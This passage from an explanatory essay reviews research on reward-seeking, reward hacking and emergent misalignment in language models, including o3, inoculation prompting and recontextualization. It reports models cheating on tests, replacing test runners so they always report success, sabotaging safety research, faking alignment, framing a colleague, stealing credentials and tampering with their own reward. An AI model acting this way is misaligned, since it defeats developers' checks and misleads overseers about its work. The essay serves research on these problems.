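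It is less clear whether o3 knowingly sided with the grader against its developers. Every checkpoint could answer direct questions about what each party preferred, but on the four coding tasks the researchers checked, o3 hardly ever mentioned anyone's preferences except the grader's. The gap may therefore have grown because o3 increasingly thought about graders and overlooked everyone else. That would still be reward-seeking by the study's definition, but it would not mean that o3 decided to defy its developers. In one transcript, however, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership condemns broken promises, reasoned that its work is usually graded on whether tests pass, and broke its promise. The researchers say they chose their transcripts as illustrations.

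Later checkpoints also mentioned the planted information more often in general. The grader gap still increased when the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled that information correctly. However, on ten of the 14 tasks, at most 1.1 per cent of the earliest checkpoint's answers met this condition.

The researchers also tried the easier method of stating each party's preferences in the prompt. This worked on models instructed to favour one party, but it showed no consistent increase over o3's training. With OpenAI's released GPT-5.5, adding one line to the prompt changed the two grader gaps from 19 and 40 points to −9 and −5. The researchers suspect that the models recognized the prompts as tests. They may be right, but they distrust the prompts partly because the results did not show the trend they expected, whereas the results from the planted documents did. The checks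 on the other models are better evidence for the trend than its match with the researchers' expectations.

Højmark and colleagues name several other limits. They studied one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. They could have missed something that influences o3 more than the grader does, such as OpenAI's written rules for its models. If they found no gap in a new model, they would not know whether it ignored its grader or the documents had failed to change its beliefs. Future models might also notice that the beliefs were planted. The researchers tested o3 before its safety training, so the results do not describe the released product.

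### Turner's conditions for being wrong

Under the rules Turner published in December 2025, his forecast fails only if a peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major laboratory or a credible replication describes a system that meets all three conditions in the table below. The preference for reward must hold across varied tasks.

| Result | Prefers reward to the task, over 70% of the time | Comes from standard training | Tries to influence the signal |
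|---|---|---|---|
| *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* | No, it tampered in about 0.02% of trials | No, researchers nudged it | Yes, in 8 trials |
| Hidden-objective model | Not tested | No, researchers trained the tendency in | No |
| Late o3, broken promises | No, breaking the promise also finishes the task | Largely | No |
| Late o3, odd and even numbers | The right kind of choice, but only one kind of task | Largely | No |
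| Redwood's cheating models | Not shown across varied tasks | Doubtful, since the training was meant to produce cheating | Arguably, by editing tests |

None of these results meets all three conditions. The model behind the 87 per cent figure fails the first, because it broke a promise but still completed the task and got the reward. In the number test, o3 gave up what the user had asked for, which is much closer to what Turner had in mind. Redwood's models come closest to the third condition, because the tests they learned to edit determined their reward. But after training on the planted documents, the cheating versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 edited the test file in only 2 per cent and 13 per cent of trials, respectively, on a task designed to tempt them.

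The third condition is stricter than Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, which does not mention tampering. A model that always abandoned its task to satisfy the grader but never tampered with it would meet the definition but not count against the forecast. Turner also expected capable systems to have some desire for reward alongside stronger desires, so the o3 results do not contradict him, though they make it harder to treat reward as a minor influence on models trained this way.

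His second forecast also requires that the behaviour appear in a model trained on no text about AI, persist after researchers remove the stereotype that AI systems behave badly, or be traceable to reinforcement learning alone. This condition helps determine whether reinforcement learning creates reward-seeking or brings out something the model learned from text about AI. The experiments on o3 cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

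They also cannot show whether o3 valued reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues deliberately do not distinguish a model that pleases its grader to avoid retraining from one that simply wants approval. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* proposes a version of the honest test that might tell the two apart. Developers would truthfully offer a model full control of its own weights and training inside an isolated system, and a model that cared only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and training a model to pass it might just teach the model to distrust such offers.

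### What reward-seeking would change about outer misalignment

If future experiments showed that a trained system pursued reward, its training objective would partly describe its aim, and developers could use the objective to predict what the system would do in situations that training never covered. If the reward function rewarded broken promises, developers could expect the system to break promises wherever it expected that function to score it. By the 2019 definitions, such a system would have little or no inner misalignment, and its bad aims would come mostly from outer misalignment.

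The description would be partial because a reward-seeker acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The two late copies of o3 in the promise experiment had the same reinforcement learning, and therefore the same rewards, yet one broke its promise 87 per cent of the time and the other 9 per cent. Nobody could have predicted that difference from the reward function alone.

The mismatch between the training objective and the developers' intentions would exist whether or not the trained model sought reward. A test that accepts only an incorrect program conflicts with those intentions even if the agent taking it has no interest in reward, or if no agent ever takes it. The agent's motives affect how the mismatch does harm. An agent that has only learned a habit of satisfying faulty tests may carry that habit into ungraded work. An agent that seeks reward may drop the habit as soon as it learns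 that the grader has changed, but it will also look for faults in the new grader.

Fixing every fault in the reward function would remove the outer misalignment, but a reward-seeker could still be dangerous. It would behave well because it expected the grader to score its work, so it would lose that reason whenever it believed nobody was checking.

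## Experiments that keep the reward and change the training prompt

The experiments on o3 changed what a model believed about its grader. Other researchers have kept the grading the same and changed the training prompt, the instructions that accompany each task. This has made models more honest or less honest, so the reward alone cannot explain how honest those models became.

### Honest answers that taught cheating

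In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) made GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, cheat more by training it only on honest work. Each task was a coding problem with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, one function had to return the smallest of three numbers, but one test gave 20 as the correct answer for 10, 20 and 0. An honest program fails that test, but the model can cheat by writing one that checks for those three numbers and returns 20.

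The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if this meant writing special cases, and warned that it would get no reward if it failed them. Under this prompt it cheated 28 per cent of the time. They then sampled ten attempts at each problem and kept only the honest solutions. They removed the instruction to cheat from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the resulting 146 examples, each pairing an ordinary request with an honest program.

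After this training, the model cheated more than before on new problems. A copy trained on the honest solutions with the instruction to cheat left in place, and it cheated less than before. The CoinRun agent failed when the test levels differed from the training levels, but here the training and test problems came from the same source.

One reader suspected that the language model that sorted the solutions had missed some cheating. The dataset was small enough to check by hand, and the researchers found and removed two or three such cases. They also saw the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and nobody had to judge which was honest.

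The researchers reported that their model cheated nearly as much as one trained in the standard way on solutions that all cheated. Another reader called this comparison misleading, because the second model was trained with the instruction to cheat and may have learned to cheat only when told to. When the researchers removed the instruction from the dishonest examples too, the model trained on them cheated the most.

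### How the reasoning could spread cheating

The model wrote out its reasoning before each program, and the researchers trained it on that reasoning as well. In half of the honest examples the reasoning included a mention of the tests, in 32 per cent a stated intention to pass them, and in 20 per cent a remark that a test was wrong. In the smallest-number problem, the reasoning included the idea of adding a special case for the faulty test, but the model then wrote the correct function. Most examples were less suspicious, and the researchers considered seven of ten picked at random to be innocent.

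The policy-gradient formula from Turner's earlier argument helps explain the result. If the reward R is 1 for an honest solution and 0 for a dishonest one, the first update is the same as fine-tuning on the honest solutions. The experiment keeps R the same but changes the situation s by pairing each solution with a prompt that did not produce it. The action a is the whole text, so training makes both the honest program and every word of the reasoning before it more likely after an ordinary request.

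Some invented figures show how this could increase cheating. Suppose that under the instruction to cheat, the model thinks about passing the tests in 50 of every 100 solutions, and cheats in 25 of those and no others. Removing the cheats leaves 75 solutions, a third of which contain such thoughts. Under an ordinary prompt, the original model has these thoughts only 10 per cent of the time, so it cheats 5 per cent of the time. Training on the remaining solutions raises the share with such thoughts from 10 to about 33 per cent. Even if training also halves the chance that these thoughts lead to cheating, from 50 to 25 per cent, because they never do in the training solutions, the model now cheats about 8 per cent of the time.

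A model that thought about passing the tests in 80 per cent of cases would start with a cheating rate of 40 per cent, and the same training would lower that to 8 per cent. This fits what happened when the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot before the training. In every case, the model cheated more than a copy trained with the original prompt.

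The results on other models also make it unlikely that "subliminal" learning explains the whole effect. In subliminal learning, a model picks up traits from another model's output even when the text shows no sign of them, but this works mainly between copies of the same model. It may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

Several readers wanted to see the results of training the model on the programs without the reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this would be a valuable test. Without it, the reasoning is a plausible cause, but the evidence is indirect.

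Turner counted the result as a success for his view of reward as reinforcement. One critic replied that this view includes two claims. The first is that training on a line of reasoning makes a model reason that way more often, which the experiment supports. The second is that training strengthens whatever internal computation produced an answer. The experiment does not test this second claim, and Turner had already conceded that it is not always true.

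The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. They also used one round of supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model would keep producing new solutions, and any new cheating would go unrewarded. One reader asked whether the tendency to cheat would persist under these conditions, and another expected cheating to fall if training went on long enough.

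### The opposite mismatch

Later in 2025, the same three researchers and several colleagues reversed the method and called it "recontextualization". They generated answers with a prompt that discouraged bad behaviour, scored them with the usual reward, and trained the model as if it had given those answers to a more permissive prompt. An honest answer then becomes an example of staying honest when the prompt allows lying.

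One experiment used short Python problems with three visible test cases, the first of which was always wrong. The reward was the number of tests passed, so it favoured cheating. The researchers sampled several answers from GPT-4.1-mini, chose the highest-scoring ones and fine-tuned the model on them. Ordinary training raised the cheating rate to as much as 33 per cent. In the best version of recontextualization, the prompt for generating answers told the model never to write special cases, and the prompt for training on those answers told it to do anything to pass the tests. The resulting model cheated only about 11 per cent of the time and solved more than 53 per cent of the problems correctly.

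This comparison changes the training data as well as the prompt, because a model told not to cheat will produce fewer cheats for the reward to reinforce. Cleaner evidence comes from an experiment on tasks with crude scoring rules, such as counting keywords. The researchers generated answers under a neutral prompt and changed only the training prompt. Gaming of the rules fell when the training prompt encouraged it, but not when the prompt was irrelevant or discouraged it. Using the same prompt to generate answers and to train increased gaming, even when that prompt told the model not to game the rules.

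In a sycophancy experiment, the researchers trained the open model Qwen3-8B-Base with a reward for both good answers and flattering the user. After three rounds, recontextualized models scored about 16.5 on a measure of what the researchers wanted, compared with about 15.5 for ordinary training, and the quality of the answers was about the same. A single language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored both quality and sycophancy, so the result depends on how that model grades.

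Recontextualization makes models somewhat worse at following instructions, perhaps because it trains them on answers that don't follow the prompt. On a standard instruction-following test, the sycophancy model scored 0.60 before the three rounds of training, 0.58 after ordinary training and about 0.55 after recontextualization.

Recontextualization had a larger drawback in an experiment that used full reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, using a lie detector that caught 70 per cent of lies, and rewarded undetected lies more than true answers. Ordinary training raised the rate of deception by as much as 48.6 percentage points from a starting level of 11.2 per cent, while one version of recontextualization lowered it by 1.7 points. But the instruction-following score, initially 0.68, fell to about 0.51 in the worst recontextualized run, compared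 with about 0.65 in ordinary training.

In this setting, even random instructions in the training prompt could reduce deception. The researchers think that mismatched prompts also make the updates smaller, because the algorithm limits how much it changes the model on text the model was unlikely to write. Some of the benefit may therefore be unrelated to what the prompt means.

### Telling a model that cheating is allowed

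Recontextualization is meant to make a model cheat less, while inoculation prompting lets the model learn a bad behaviour and is meant to keep it from spreading. Anthropic describes the technique as asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, then leaving the request out when people use the model. In a simple example from *Inoculation Prompting*, every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompt says that the model always speaks Spanish, the model learns to use capitals but still answers in English once that line is removed.

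Anthropic applied this to cheating in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025). The team took coding environments from the company's real training, whose tests a model could fool, and gave models information about how to fool them. The models learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the reward had never involved, such as cooperating with malicious users, sabotaging safety research and pretending to be aligned. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

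Three measures helped: preventing the cheating, training the model on varied examples of safe behaviour, and telling it during training that the cheating was acceptable. The third greatly reduced the broader misbehaviour, even though the model still cheated and was still rewarded for it.

The original theory was that the model no longer learned to disobey, because the instructions now matched what the reward reinforced. A member of the project behind an earlier paper came to doubt this in a forum discussion also titled *Inoculation prompting*. He suggested that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the behavior shown in the training examples, so training doesn't strengthen a cheating persona.

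The technique does not remove the cheating. *Vili Kohonen's Shortform* argues that developers should not use it to stop cheating, because it is mainly a way to keep bad traits from generalizing.

### Attempts to reproduce the result

Outside researchers could not use Anthropic's models or environments, so they built their own. Three attempts in 2026 gave different results.

| Study | Models | Broad misbehaviour after learning to cheat | Effect of changing the prompt |
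|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and gpt-oss, two sizes of each | Inconsistent | Unclear |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b | Almost none | Forbidding cheating made no difference |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Clear increase | Allowing cheating largely prevented it |

The first experiment came from AISI. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained models on competitive programming problems with three built-in exploits. In one version, they described the exploits in the prompt and asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to cheat in most settings, but other misbehaviour appeared inconsistently. The highest overall misalignment rate reported for this version was 8.6 per cent.

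In another version, Olmo 7B learned about the exploits from invented documents, and one run reached 12.8 per cent. Most of this came from a single test, in which the model had the chance to expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the law, and did so 65 per cent of the time.

Golechha and colleagues also trained Olmo 7B under six prompts, ranging from ones that forbade cheating to ones that invited it. The model learned to cheat under all six, and soonest when invited. On two of the tests, the most misaligned models had been trained with inoculation prompts, the opposite of what Anthropic found. But the model was small, each prompt had only one run, and the training included a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In other experiments, models trained with this penalty often cheated while writing as if they were solving the problem honestly, and they showed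 less misalignment. So the penalty, a setting of the learning algorithm, may have hidden the effect.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) told their two models nothing about possible exploits, and the models found many on their own. In one environment, gpt-oss-120b replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success, often after writing a phrase such as "let's cheat". Both models went on to cheat in unfamiliar environments but showed almost no other misbehaviour.

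The researchers then tried to provoke misalignment by telling the models during training that cheating was the mark of a broken, unsafe model. If disobedience in training leads to wider misalignment, a model that cheats under this prompt should become more misaligned. Cheating dipped, then recovered, and misalignment did not change. This counts somewhat against the disobedience theory, but the models had already learned to cheat before the prompt was introduced and never mentioned the prompt in their reasoning, so they may have ignored it.

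The difference from Anthropic's result is hard to explain. Both models became broadly misaligned after supervised training on insecure code, so they were not immune. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a model may acquire an identity as a cheat if it learns only a few tricks, but just a set of tools if it learns many unrelated ones. They admit that this explanation is somewhat post hoc. They also think a model may learn from documents about reward hacking to see it as a single, sinister trait.

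The clearest replication is by Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, with five runs per condition. The models that learned to cheat did so nearly 100 per cent of the time by the end of training. They scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined ten measures of misalignment. Models trained with a prompt that described cheating as aligned behaviour also learned to cheat, but scored about the same as models that never learned to.

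Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same message earlier. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents, totaling 200 million tokens (word fragments), that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The usual reinforcement learning followed, without the inoculation prompt. The model spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debate. Yet after learning to cheat it was more misaligned, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55, whereas a sentence in the training prompt had reduced misalignment. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad character instead of breaking it.

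### When the prompt leaves a trigger behind

A model that behaves well without the training prompt may still misbehave when its input contains or resembles that prompt. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Models trained without an inoculation prompt said their name was Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the format of the training examples. Most models trained with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did so when the prompt was absent. But they did so nearly every time it was present, and some did so even when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character.

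Anthropic's models learned from their own answers and wrote out their reasoning, so Dubiński and colleagues tested each of those conditions separately. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for them. Given the same prompt, the model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 12 per cent of the time if it had trained on its own false answers, and 22 per cent if it had trained on another model's. Including written reasoning also made misaligned answers less frequent but did not eliminate them. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the rates may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

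Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with even an arbitrary fixed prompt can make a behaviour depend on that prompt, so that it disappears when the prompt is removed. Some of the apparent benefit of inoculation may therefore come from using a fixed prompt in training, regardless of its content. As a remedy, they tested rewording the prompt from one example to the next.

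Developers therefore have to judge the training prompt together with the prompts people later use. An inoculated model might be safe for customers who ask for recipes but unsafe for a programmer whose instructions happen to resemble the training prompt.

### What one reward cannot predict

In Jose and Stastny's main comparison, the same faulty tests graded both groups of models, and both groups learned to cheat nearly every time. Their training prompts differed by a few sentences, and only one group became broadly misaligned. Someone who knew the reward function but not the prompts would have had no reason to predict different outcomes.

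The reward still mattered a great deal. When Jose and Stastny fixed the environment so that cheating no longer worked, misalignment stayed low without inoculation. In the lie-detector experiment, ordinary training with a detector that caught 95 per cent of lies reduced deception from 11.2 to 4.4 per cent. Recontextualization reduced it only to 6.0 per cent, so leaving the prompt unchanged worked slightly better when the reward was good.

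A later experiment at Anthropic also points to the reward. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew were hackable. In simulations, it stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to obtain an answer key. The checkpoint that training started from never made such attacks. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, which is one of Turner's three conditions for his forecast to fail. It appeared aligned where there was no obvious grader to satisfy.

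Qi and colleagues call reward hacking a plausible cause of recent real incidents. Their comparison with the starting checkpoint cannot separate the effect of faulty rewards from the effect of much more reinforcement learning, though results from Jose and Stastny's repaired environment suggest that the faults matter. Qi and colleagues still recommend inoculation prompting because they expect some reward hacking to go undetected however carefully developers check their environments.

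A faulty reward can make a bad outcome much more likely without guaranteeing it. The reward is still worth fixing, but the outcome also depends on the rest of the training setup, including the prompt.

Inoculation leaves the reward as far from what developers want as it was before. They still don't want programs that fool tests, even though the training prompt asks for them, and the model still learns to cheat. The prompt changes how far the damage spreads to the model's other behavior. One could argue that inoculation does remove the mismatch if outer misalignment is defined as a gap between the reward and the instruction, because a model told to pass the tests by any means is then rewarded for following its instruction.

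### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The perfect-labels experiment is harder to blame on the reward, because every example ended in an honest program. The natural reply is that the labels were perfect only for outcomes. This reply relies on the stricter of the two meanings of good feedback from the discussion of Shah's coding assistant, which requires feedback to account for a system's reasons as well. By that standard, the researchers rewarded a model for thinking about how to cheat.

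This argument is partly right. The labels decided which solutions went into the dataset, but the loss function scored the model on every word of them. A loss that trains a model to reproduce thoughts about special cases doesn't match the intention to get honest programs, and anyone could have seen this by reading the examples. In that sense, the training objective was faulty before training began.

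Yet the copy trained with the instruction to cheat left in place learned from the same reasoning, and it cheated less. If that reasoning were bad in itself, it should have done harm there too. A defender of the reply can say that reasoning about how to pass a faulty test is fine when the prompt includes the subject and bad when it does not. This is sensible, but it means that nobody can judge the feedback without looking at the prompt, so the judgment is no longer about the reward alone.

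The reply is also hard to act on. One reader predicted that removing examples that mention an intention to pass the tests would at least halve the effect in models other than GPT-4o-mini. Such a filter would be easy to apply, but if part of the effect in GPT-4o-mini was subliminal, filtering based on the reasoning could not remove that part. In reinforcement learning, penalizing suspicious thoughts may teach a model to stop writing them down while it continues to cheat, so many researchers avoid doing this.

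### Calling the whole setup misaligned

Another option is to call the training setup, including its prompts, misaligned. Wentworth's definition, which depends on whether performance in training is a good proxy for performance in use, is awkward to apply here. The proxy is excellent if performance means giving honest solutions, since the training and test problems came from the same source, but poor if it means a low loss, since fine-tuning lowers the loss on the examples and yet the model cheated more.

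The setup is clearly outer aligned under Hubinger's 2020 definition, at least as far as cheating is concerned, because a model that perfectly reproduced the honest solutions, given unlimited data of the same kind, would never cheat. The increase in cheating appeared in a model that had only partly learned from 146 examples and had picked up their reasoning more readily than their endings. Any definition based only on perfect models will miss this kind of fault.

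The experiments support the causal claim that changing this prompt, with everything else in the setup fixed, makes this model cheat more. That is more useful to a developer than the statement that a setup is misaligned, which would apply equally to a wrong test, a careless prompt or a badly chosen penalty. The claim also has to be about a specific model, because training on the 146 honest solutions, with the instruction to cheat removed, made GPT-4o cheat more and GPT-4.1 cheat less. A single verdict on the labels, prompt and loss together would therefore be wrong for one of the two models.
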